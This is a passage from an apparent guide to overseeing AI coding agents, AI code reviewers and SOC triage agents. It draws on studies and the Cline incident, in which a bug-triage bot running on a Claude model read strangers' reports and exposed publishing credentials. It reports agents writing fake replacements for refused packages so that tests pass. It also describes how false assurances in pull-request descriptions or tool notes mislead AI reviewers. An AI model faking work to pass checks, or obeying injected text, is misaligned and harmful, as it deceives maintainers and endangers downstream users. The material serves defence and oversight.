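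An agent that is refused a package may fake it if it has no acceptable alternative. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they couldn't legitimately obtain. In all 16 runs of one system without a rule against faking the package, the agent wrote a fake replacement that made the tests pass. With a rule in the prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. The best remedy combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. With both in place, neither of two models faked the package in any of 16 runs with a simpler agent. The message that refuses a package should tell the agent how to report that it is stuck. Reviewers should also look for new code with the same name as a refused package.

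The agent must not be able to disable or bypass the checks. Bagmar and Saraf built a hook that examines install commands, and it caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios, but Sharma and colleagues note that it doesn't read manifests. A hook on a developer's machine has to recognize every route to the registry, and Eriksen lists four commands that would have fetched `react-codeshift`. A company can cover every route by running its own copy of the registry, which supplies only packages that have passed the checks, and blocking the machines where agents work from reaching public registries. A private registry takes effort to maintain, but it also protects against the unfamiliar sources that agents tend to accept.

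Approving new package names is the only step that always takes a person's time. If Twist and Zhang's 1.3% is about right, a team with 1,000 agent-written pull requests a month would see 13 that add packages. Such pull requests added about six packages each on average, mostly because a few set up whole new projects, so the approver might face 80 names a month, many of them well known. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 13 hours. The approver should see who publishes the package, when it first appeared and what the agent would use it for, and should check whether the project already has a package that does the job. If it does, the agent can use that one and nobody has to vet a new publisher.

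## Automatic merging and AI bots in build and release pipelines

After someone or something has chosen a package version, the change still has to pass through the project's pipeline before it reaches users. Suppose a small company publishes a library for calendar files, which other companies build into their products. Each change to the library goes through six steps:

1. Proposal. A person, a coding agent or an update bot opens a pull request.
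2. Tests. The pipeline builds the changed project and runs its tests.
3. Approval. A reviewer accepts the change.
4. Merge. The change becomes part of the main copy of the code.
5. Build. The pipeline packages the main copy as a release.
6. Publication. A job that holds a publishing credential uploads the release to a registry, and anyone can install it.

Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate check package registries and open a pull request when a dependency has a new version. Auto-merge accepts a pull request once it meets set conditions, such as passing its tests and having one approval. That approval used to come from a person but can now come from software.

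### How a path loses its last person

GitHub has removed the need for a person at several steps. In March 2026, it began letting administrators skip the human approval previously required before pipeline jobs could run on its coding agent's changes (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). On August 27, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews by Copilot code review, its AI reviewer, to pull requests opened by bots. On September 1, it announced that Copilot code review could also approve pull requests (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). These approvals are off by default, but once an administrator turns them on, they count toward the number a project requires.

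At the calendar company, one engineer set up the update bot and turned on auto-merge, expecting a colleague to give the required approval. Months later, an administrator let Copilot approve pull requests to shorten the queue, without knowing that every merge triggers a release. Each decision was reasonable, but together they bypass the human review the engineer expected, so a new package version can now reach customers without anyone at the company seeing it.

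An AI reviewer may not check the files changed in a dependency update. According to *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review*, Copilot ignores dependency management files, including common lockfiles, and these are often the only files an update bot changes. A team can test whether its AI reviewer approves such changes by opening a harmless pull request that changes only these files.

It is unclear how many projects let changes through without human involvement. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) received an AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these. The data end in April 2026, before Copilot could approve pull requests. They also don't include human reviews, so people may have checked many of these changes too.

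High acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studied nf-core, a community that builds software for scientific data analysis. nf-core merged 98.5% of the pull requests from the Renovate bot, half of them within about ten hours. The updates may have been good, or reviewers may have stopped reading them. The community doesn't accept everything a bot proposes, since it merged only 72% of the pull requests from Dependabot, another bot.

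### What passing tests show

When tests pass with a new package version, the features they cover still produce the results the tests check for. Untested features may be broken, and the new version may also do something else, such as copying files. Because the tests run the package's code, the test job, like an agent's environment, should hold no credentials.

*Update from Hell* (2026) collects update pull requests in which people had to change the project's own code or tests after a bot changed the version number. One of them upgraded glob, a package for finding files by name, from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The updates were chosen for being difficult, so the collection can't show how common such updates are.

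A team can measure what its tests would catch by deliberately breaking a package. An engineer makes one of the package's functions return a wrong answer, runs the tests, and repeats this for every function the project uses. Suppose the tests detect 60% of these faults. If the project merges 500 updates a year and 1 in 200 breaks something it uses, about one broken update a year will pass the tests (500 × 0.005 × 0.4).

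### When auto-merge is worth it

The best argument for auto-merge is that people are slow to install fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that projects using Maven, a package system for Java, adopted security updates in 9 days when a bot proposed them and in 89 days when a developer did. Bots may have handled the easier updates, which would explain part of the gap.

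Automated pull requests don't help if nobody merges them. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as others, but merged only about a third of those requests. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues. The outdated dependencies may not explain all of that difference, because a team that neglects updates probably neglects other things too.

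Auto-merge makes sense for a package update if:

- the package is already on the company's approved list, and the new version has passed the checks before installation, including the cooldown
- the pull request changes only the manifest and lockfile and isn't a major upgrade
- the tests catch most deliberate faults in that package
- the test job holds no credentials
- someone can restore the old version within minutes
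- merging does not publish anything.

The last condition matters most for software that other people install. It also saves reviewers' time, because a person can approve one release containing 20 updates instead of each update separately, if they have some evidence about what changed.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. The project's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes how an AI bot that sorted Cline's bug reports opened a route to the project's publishing credentials.

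The project added the bot on December 21, 2025. Whenever anyone on GitHub filed a report, a Claude model read it and could run commands on the machine where the job ran. On GitHub itself, the bot could only read the code and edit bug reports, not change the code. The problem was that a stranger's report could influence which commands it ran. The job also shared a build cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published nightly test releases.

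Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on February 9, then removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, which seemed to confirm the job was done, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

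At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It remained available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). The release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. The program file was otherwise identical to the previous version's, so ordinary tests of Cline's features would have passed.

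The attacker is unknown, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. Even so, it is clear which separations were missing.

| What needed separating | Situation before the incident | Cline's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and commands | The bot read text from strangers and could run commands | Removed the bot; any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands |
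| The bot's job and the release job | Both could use the same cache | Jobs with publishing credentials no longer use the cache |
| Test releases and production releases | Credentials for nightly releases could also publish production ones, according to SafeDep | Cline is re-evaluating all its automation credentials |
| The credential and the place of use | Whoever held the token could publish from outside the pipeline | Only the pipeline can publish to npm, and each release carries a signed record of its source |

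Cline also now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page, a check it lacked on February 9.

The signed record would expose a release that someone published from their own computer. It would be less useful against an attacker who controlled the release job, since that job produces the record. Requiring a person to approve each production release would help against such an attacker, but Cline's list of corrections doesn't include this.

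### Can an AI reviewer replace the human one?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that keeping human approval creates a queue without providing real assurance, because agents write code faster than people can read it and someone scanning changed lines is poorly placed to find the deeper mistakes.

The most detailed current measurement gives this argument some support. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built the CRBugBench benchmark from 1,000 past changes, each containing a known bug, to 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had found about half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest later. The AI reviewers had to rank their findings by severity. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.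 A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

| Reviewer | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found later | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100%, by design | 0%, by design | 50% |
| Best AI reviewer | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The researchers made the two groups equal in size, so the human figure of 50% isn't a measured detection rate, and the table can't show that AI reviews better than people. The AI missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers caught. If the company dropped its human reviewers, about another tenth of the known bugs would get through.

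The 82.1% figure is also optimistic because it adds up separate reviews. The paper cites an experiment in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

AI reviewers did worse on company code than on the open-source projects, with the detection rate falling by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two proprietary projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so a reviewer more often needed to know how the rest of the system worked. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found much weaker results on its own set of defects, with the strongest agent catching about a third. Results depend on which bugs and agents a study includes, so a company should test its AI reviewer on bugs from its own history.

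The agents in CRBugBench mostly read code and spent only about 8% of their steps running it. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. The bugs were accidental, but an attacker can write a reassuring description on purpose.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this kind of trust directly. They took 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with one version containing a security flaw and one with the flaw corrected. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged whether functions were vulnerable, in 16,572 audits. Some audits included notes from a code analysis program, and the researchers falsified some of these notes. A false assurance described a missing safety check as present, while a false alarm described an existing check as missing. The code alone was enough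 to disprove either one.

False assurances led models to miss more flaws. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws in 83 functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop was 19 points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms didn't significantly reduce any model's accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the check and found it. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only about 28% of false assurances.

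When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually have caught both. A statement that the code is safe seems to lead a model to stop checking, much as an empty search did with the triage agents.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could have been chance. Checking each note in a separate call, then showing the reviewer which notes the code contradicted, worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and could have been chance.

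The models judged single functions in isolation, most of them without extended reasoning, so an agent that can run code might do better. Still, an AI reviewer in a pipeline may read assurances that the tests passed, the scanner found nothing and the update is compatible. It would be sensible to check these against the original results in a separate step, or to leave them out of the reviewer's input.

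An AI reviewer can also cause unnecessary changes. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Copilot reviewed five pull requests that needed no corrections, and two coding models then responded to its comments. Each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. If an agent acts on every comment, the pipeline should treat its edits as a new change and rerun the tests.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports fully automatic review only for narrow, low-consequence changes. That seems right for now, although the rapid improvement in 2026 could soon widen the range. For other changes, an AI review is an additional check that takes little effort, but a person should still give final approval.

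### Settings to check

Project settings, unlike a written policy, determine what the pipeline will accept. The details below are for GitHub, but the questions apply to any code host.

- Who may approve a change? People who know the affected files should approve them. Changes to the pipeline, the publishing settings and the AI reviewer's instructions need a named owner. Copilot reads its instructions from the branch under review, according to GitHub, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review.
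- Does a bot's approval count? Administrators can turn Copilot's approvals on or off for a company or project, and limit them to certain files. An approval disappears when someone adds another commit. Copilot then has to review the change again, but in automatic mode it reviews each pull request only once unless the team selects "Review new pushes" (GitHub).
- Can an author approve its own change? If you ask Copilot's coding agent for a pull request, your approval doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it (GitHub). The team should test whether Copilot's approval would count there. Copilot would then be both author and reviewer.
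- What happens if a review fails? In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Copilot's full review of one pull request wouldn't start. It fell back to its lightest setting, and later requests produced no review at all. A missing review should block the merge.
- Which jobs read public text? This includes bug reports, comments and pull requests from strangers. If a language model processes that text, its job should have no credentials, no ability to run commands and no cache in common with a release job.
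- Which jobs hold publishing credentials? Ideally only the release job does, and it gets a credential that expires within minutes. The team should also check whether agents' changes can start jobs that hold secrets without a person's approval, which is the step that GitHub made optional in March.
- Does the system log emergency overrides? An administrator may need to merge an urgent fix at 3 a.m. without a second approval. The log should record who did it, what changed and why, and a colleague should get a message straight away and review the change the next working day. No bot should be able to use the override.

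### One pipeline before and after correction

The calendar company works through these questions and changes its pipeline.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The bot proposes every new version | The bot waits for the cooldown, and major upgrades go to a person |
| Tests | The test job holds the publishing token | The test job holds no credentials |
| Approval | Copilot's approval is enough for any file | An ordinary program checks the conditions for auto-merge, and a person approves everything else |
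| Merge | Automatic after tests and one approval | Automatic only for updates that meet the conditions |
| Build | Uses a cache that every job can write to | Starts from a clean machine |
| Publication | Every merge publishes a release | A maintainer approves each release |
| Bug reports | An AI bot reads them and can run commands | The bot can only suggest a label from a fixed list |

Suppose a package that calculates repeating events has a new minor version. For a monthly meeting on the 31st, the old version skipped shorter months, while the new one moves the meeting to the last day of those months. The company's tests don't include a meeting on the 31st.

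In the old pipeline, the bot proposes the update at 2:00 a.m. and the tests pass at 2:06. Copilot approves the update at 2:11 without checking the lockfile, it is merged automatically, and the new release is public at 2:20. By 9:00, other companies' customers have meetings scheduled on the wrong days. The calendar company can publish a corrected release, but it can't make anyone install it.

In the corrected pipeline, the tests still pass and the update merges overnight, but the release waits for approval. The pipeline first runs the old and new builds on 500 saved calendar files and lists every difference. At 10:00, a maintainer sees that 12 files now produce different dates, all for meetings on the 31st. The maintainer holds the release, adds a test for such meetings and returns to the old package version until the company decides which behavior it wants.

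The correction delays every release until a maintainer is available. For an urgent security fix, the on-call maintainer can approve a release at night after looking at the same comparison. The comparison also misses any bug that the 500 files don't trigger. If none of them had contained a meeting on the 31st, the list would have been empty and the maintainer would probably have approved the release. Each time a customer reports a wrong date, the company should therefore add a calendar file that reproduces it.

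## Making human review catch the AI's errors

The maintainer who held back the calendar release had a list of 12 changed files to examine. Many reviewers of AI output get only a verdict, a short explanation and an accept button, and automation bias makes them more likely to click it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as disabling an employee's account because the AI wrongly called it compromised. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system never flagged it. Accepting the AI's wrong verdict that an alert is harmless has elements of both, because following the bad advice means missing an attack.

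People can also trust a system too little. Liu and Gao note that false alarms are a common cause. An analyst who has investigated forty false alarms from one tool may well dismiss the next alert, even if it is real.

### What makes people check less

Reviewers correct fewer AI errors when each correction takes even a little extra work. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. That group let more wrong figures through, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as evidence of automation bias. But it also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the other group).

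The kind of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. A security reviewer may likewise notice a wrong address in an AI summary but miss an error about what the address means. People who viewed AI favorably also missed more errors, and offering a small bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference.

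People defer more to an output when it is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military studies in which people were especially likely to skip verification when their mental workload was high.

A long run of correct outputs can also make reviewers careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct.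 The study had no group that skipped the first ten suggestions, so it can't show how much of the drop they caused. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, starting with three correct figures had no effect, but three may be too few to build trust.

A more accurate AI can still be safer even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. For example, if an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and reviewers then catch only 50% of its errors instead of 80%, the share of outputs that are wrong and get past review still falls, from 1% to 0.5%. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that reviewers still catch 80% of the errors.

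### Microsoft's trial of phishing triage

The most relevant experiment is in Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Bono works at Microsoft and the trial tested Microsoft's own phishing agent, so the company had an interest in the result. The trial is still unusually useful because it used professional analysts and real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

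The 167 analysts each judged 25 emails as malicious or not. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) got the emails that the agent called malicious first, and saw its verdict and explanation for every email.
- The "Blind" group (59) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

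The agent had judged all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. One malicious email had a "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email had a "malicious" verdict, each with a plausible explanation. Bono told the Aware group that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" ones were correct, which was true of the queue they saw. Pay depended on speed and accuracy.

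The table shows how often analysts were wrong about each kind of email. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% | No |
| "Malicious", planted error | 54% | 48% | No |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| "Not malicious", planted error | 46% | 17% | Yes |

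The last row is worrying because analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the threat 46% of the time (26 of 56), compared with 17% (9 of 52) for analysts who saw no verdict. The deliberately mislabeled emails came from the same pool as the other malicious emails, so the wrong verdict probably explains most of the gap. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

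Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts without checking them, partly because the Aware group spent more time on malicious emails. That may be right, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizable effect on those verdicts too. Both groups also wrongly judged about half of these harmless emails to be malicious, so whatever checking they did often failed.

The verdicts also helped. Without them, analysts flagged more than a third of the harmless emails. A "not malicious" label made analysts less suspicious, which was useful for 19 emails in the queue and harmful for one.

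### Should "harmless" verdicts skip review?

Bono argues that a SOC should close emails without review when the agent judges them "not malicious", because people mostly agree with the agent and add little by checking these verdicts. Microsoft's product already does this. Analysts would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group did. The Blind group's results suggest that about 83% of the gain comes from not having to read the closed emails, and the rest comes from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

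The 6.5 figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes, because it made none on this collection. But the collection included only 11 malicious emails, too few to rule out that the agent misses nearly a quarter of threats. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, Bono's estimate falls to 3.1 times.

The reviewers mostly agreed with the AI, but they still caught 54% of its wrong "not malicious" verdicts. How much this helps depends on how many such errors the AI makes. The table assumes that a reviewer spends 50 seconds on each email, the Aware group's average, so reviewing 1,000 verdicts takes about 14 hours.

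| Wrong verdicts per 1,000 "not malicious" | Threats found by review | Threats still missed | Review time per threat found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 27 | 23 | About half an hour |
| 27 (2.7%) | 15 | 12 | About an hour |
| 1 (0.1%) | About half of one | About half of one | About 26 hours |

The middle row comes from Bono's own figures. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious. The planted errors imitate an agent that misses 20% of malicious emails and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts, rates that Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Out of 1,000 reported emails, such an agent would clear about 882, and 24 of those (2.7%) would be malicious.

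Spending an hour of an analyst's time seems reasonable to catch a phishing email that could give an attacker someone's password. Twenty-six hours is much harder to justify, unless the emails went to people who can approve large payments. Review also produces false alarms, which the table leaves out. The Aware group wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless emails, so reviewing 1,000 verdicts would produce at least 130 false alarms.

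Closing alerts without review also reduces protection somewhat. If the agent misses 20% of threats and analysts confirm 88% of those it flags, the SOC catches about 70% of all threats. If analysts also review the "not malicious" verdicts and catch 54% of the errors, it catches 81%. The control group, which had no AI, caught 79%. Bono found no significant difference between the 70% and the 79%, but a trial this size could easily fail to detect a real one.

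The case for closing without review is therefore strong when the agent is accurate and a miss does little harm. In the earlier formula for deciding whether review is worthwhile, the catch rate here would be 0.54, but the error rate has to come from the agent in use, since the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed between 3.1% and 70.2% of attacks. The catch rate could fall when errors are rarer. Bono's analysts knew that about one verdict in twenty was wrong, and people who expect one in a thousand will probably look less carefully.

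### Training and familiar work

Some people resist wrong advice better than others. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

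When the AI was wrong and the participant could have seen this from the picture, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2% (adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI). The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, which suggests that people can become more resistant to bad advice without rejecting more good advice. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public barely reacted. Telling reviewers how well an AI has performed may be more useful when they have some training.

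Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference between the cadets and the public to military and AI education, but they did not assign anyone to receive it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The study also tested only errors of commission, so it provides little evidence about whether cadets would notice what a system didn't flag.

Reviewers also catch AI errors better when the work is familiar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that disagree about automation bias. Much of the evidence for the bias came from paid online workers doing tasks they had no stake in. Three studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias, and the four studies that found none all involved such experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight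 MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7. The number stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

However, experience only partly protects reviewers from the AI's errors. In the mammogram study, wrong suggestions reduced very experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%. Bono's participants were professionals doing a standard SOC task, and the wrong verdicts clearly affected them, so a SOC shouldn't assume that its analysts are immune because they know the work.

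### What SOC practitioners fear and propose

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance came first in almost every interview, ahead of invented facts and data leaks. The consequence that worried practitioners most was missed attacks. Their explanations for over-reliance included time pressure, exhaustion, growing trust, and persuasive answers that turn out to be wrong. Some also thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI.

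One engineer argued that over-reliance would stop mattering if models stopped making errors. Evidence on accurate systems suggests a more dangerous period before then, when errors are rare enough that nobody looks for them.

A majority wanted models to lean toward false alarms and leave the final decision to people. This would reduce the errors that Bono's reviewers were most likely to accept because of the AI. But it would give analysts more to read, so it makes most sense for alerts where a miss would do serious damage.

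Others proposed that two people approve an output before it takes effect, as some SOCs already do with response playbooks. This works only if the second person looks at the evidence. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if it came from an AI instead of a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, because it raised more false alarms. The finding about wrong first opinions is another reason for a SOC to keep the AI label on text that a colleague passes along.

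Nearly all of the practitioners suggested having the model retrieve the organization's own documents to reduce errors, but only one mentioned doing it. Many wanted the model to give explanations and sources, although one engineer pointed out that a model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

### Designing a review that works

Explanations alone are a weak safeguard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) mentions an explanation tool in a working SOC that got little use and did not make analysts more accurate. If the AI says a sign-in is harmless, a link to the matching VPN record lets the analyst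 check that claim in seconds, while a paragraph of explanation gives them more to read.

A stronger option is to have analysts open the log and record a verdict and a reason before they see what the AI decided. *AI Watchdog* reports that designs of this kind, which withhold the AI's answer or require a prior judgment, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such designs failed in a test where 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

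Having analysts record a judgment before they see the AI's may help most when they are confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. The study had only 27 participants, and the researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment, but it suggests that an analyst who doesn't understand an alert will probably accept the AI's answer even after judging the alert first. Analysts who record low confidence should be able to send the case to a colleague before seeing the AI's answer.

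Having analysts judge before they see the AI's verdict takes as long as working without AI, so it suits a few important decisions, such as closing an alert on an administrator's account. For the rest, a SOC can hide the verdict on a random sample. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw no verdict caught more of the threats that the planted errors concealed, but they also flagged far more harmless emails, which is a good reason not to hide every verdict.

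Outside security, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that, on questions where a model had low confidence, seeing its suggested answers helped people when the model was right but gave them no meaningful help when it was wrong. People who answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. A SOC could ask an analyst "Did this employee have a VPN session at 9:40?" without revealing that the AI's verdict depends on the answer.

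Reviewers can still infer an AI's verdict after its label is removed if the way cases are presented gives it away. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who could see in their worklist which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some read all of those together in one viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the two programs didn't work well together. In a SOC, the order of the queue, a color or a prefilled closure note could also reveal the verdict. Cases with hidden verdicts should be mixed in with the others and shown in the same format.

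A tool can also show reviewers the arguments against the AI's verdict. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third group had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately than those who saw one suggestion. People with the single suggestion were faster when it was right. The participants weren't doing their regular jobs, and each judged only two illegal posts, so the benefit may differ in size for analysts.

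For the impossible-traveler alert, the screen might show that the Singapore address is on the company's VPN list, but also that the device is new and the account turned on mail forwarding four minutes later. An ordinary program should retrieve these records, because an AI that writes the evidence for and against an attack can leave the same fact out of both. The screen should also show what nobody could check. The incident tool that Hahn and colleagues built with a SOC's analysts has a separate section for missing data and assumptions, and it instructs the model to write that information is unavailable instead of guessing.

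These studies show that heavy workloads make people skip checks, but none of them tests a limit on the number of approvals. A team can base a limit on how long a proper check takes. If opening the log and comparing it with the verdict takes four minutes, an analyst who spends two hours of a shift on approvals can handle 30. Any more should wait, go to someone else or follow a rule that the team has chosen in advance. If the queue needs 300 approvals a shift, the manager has to hire people, narrow what needs approval or openly accept that the AI decides most cases.

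Reviewers need to be able to reject an AI verdict without extra work or a penalty. In many ticket systems, accepting a verdict takes one click while rejecting it opens a form. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, this arrangement led people to make fewer corrections. Asking for one piece of evidence in both cases would even out the work. Managers also shouldn't count refusals against an analyst's closure targets. When an analyst refuses a containment action during an attack, somebody with authority over the affected system has to take the case immediately, or the analyst will feel pressure to approve the action. None of the studies measured the effect of this kind of authority, but without it a reviewer who spots a mistake may still let it through.

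### When juniors no longer do triage

All of these designs need people who can judge an alert on their own. Analysts usually learn this by triaging routine alerts, the work SOCs are most eager to give to AI. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that skills would fade, asking, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The analyst expected SOCs to eventually depend completely on the models. Several practitioners thought only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others considered the models most useful to juniors.

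Loss of skill in SOCs is so far more a fear than a measured effect. Similar worries exist in medicine, with not much more evidence. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes loss of skill as a long-term risk because doctors get fewer chances to practice. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* says AI help can improve trainees' immediate diagnoses while reducing the number of explanations they think of themselves. Liu and Gao cite research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

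Bono's trial offers slight evidence that practice helps analysts catch malicious emails. Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of them than their more experienced colleagues did, probably, Bono suggests, because juniors spend more of their working day on reported phishing emails. If so, recent practice matters more for this task than seniority, and both juniors and seniors would get worse at it if an agent took the work over.

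AI can also help juniors learn. The security chief of one large company told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training assistant had made onboarding much faster, partly by writing new exercises so that nobody could memorize the old questions. Another SOC lets juniors query a knowledge base instead of interrupting senior staff. Both uses seem sensible, but faster onboarding doesn't show that new analysts can tell when a model is wrong.

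A SOC can protect the skill by reserving some routine triage for people. Junior analysts could take the cases where the AI's verdict is hidden. Everyone else could practice during a full day of manual triage each month, which is already useful as a fallback for auto-close. The reserved cases should include plenty of ordinary, harmless alerts, because juniors who see only what the AI couldn't settle won't learn what normal activity looks like on their network.

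They also need to explain their verdicts, since analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues were often right without being able to say why. A senior analyst could spend half an hour a week reviewing five cases with a junior, including one the AI got wrong. For each case, the senior analyst would ask which record settles it before showing the AI's answer. This session should count as part of the shift's workload, because it will be the first meeting people want to cancel in a busy week.

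## Finding outputs that escaped review and undoing their effects

Some unverified outputs will take effect even in a well-run SOC, because reviewers miss errors and some outputs never reach a reviewer. The team can find these outputs later only if it has a record of each output to compare with what changed.

### What to record

This invented record covers one closed alert:

```
output           T-88172
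system           triage agent 3.2, model build 1009
instructions     traveler-v7
authority        auto-triage policy 4, SOC manager
input            alert 55120: impossible traveler, m.roux
searches         VPN address list: 1 record
                 VPN log: 1 record
                 mail log: FAILED (timeout)
proposed action  close as benign
shown to         j.brandt  14:02:10
approved by      j.brandt  14:02:14
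evidence opened  none
effect           alert closed 14:02:15 (from ticket system)
```

The analyst approved this closure after four seconds without opening any evidence, although one of the three searches had failed. The verdict may still be right, but the team has good reason to reopen the alert.

The record should include the model build because a vendor can change the model behind a product without renaming it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) also calls for recording the exact input the model received and the rule that turned its output into an action. The record should also distinguish a failed search from a search that found nothing, as in the transcripts that Tsegai and colleagues kept.

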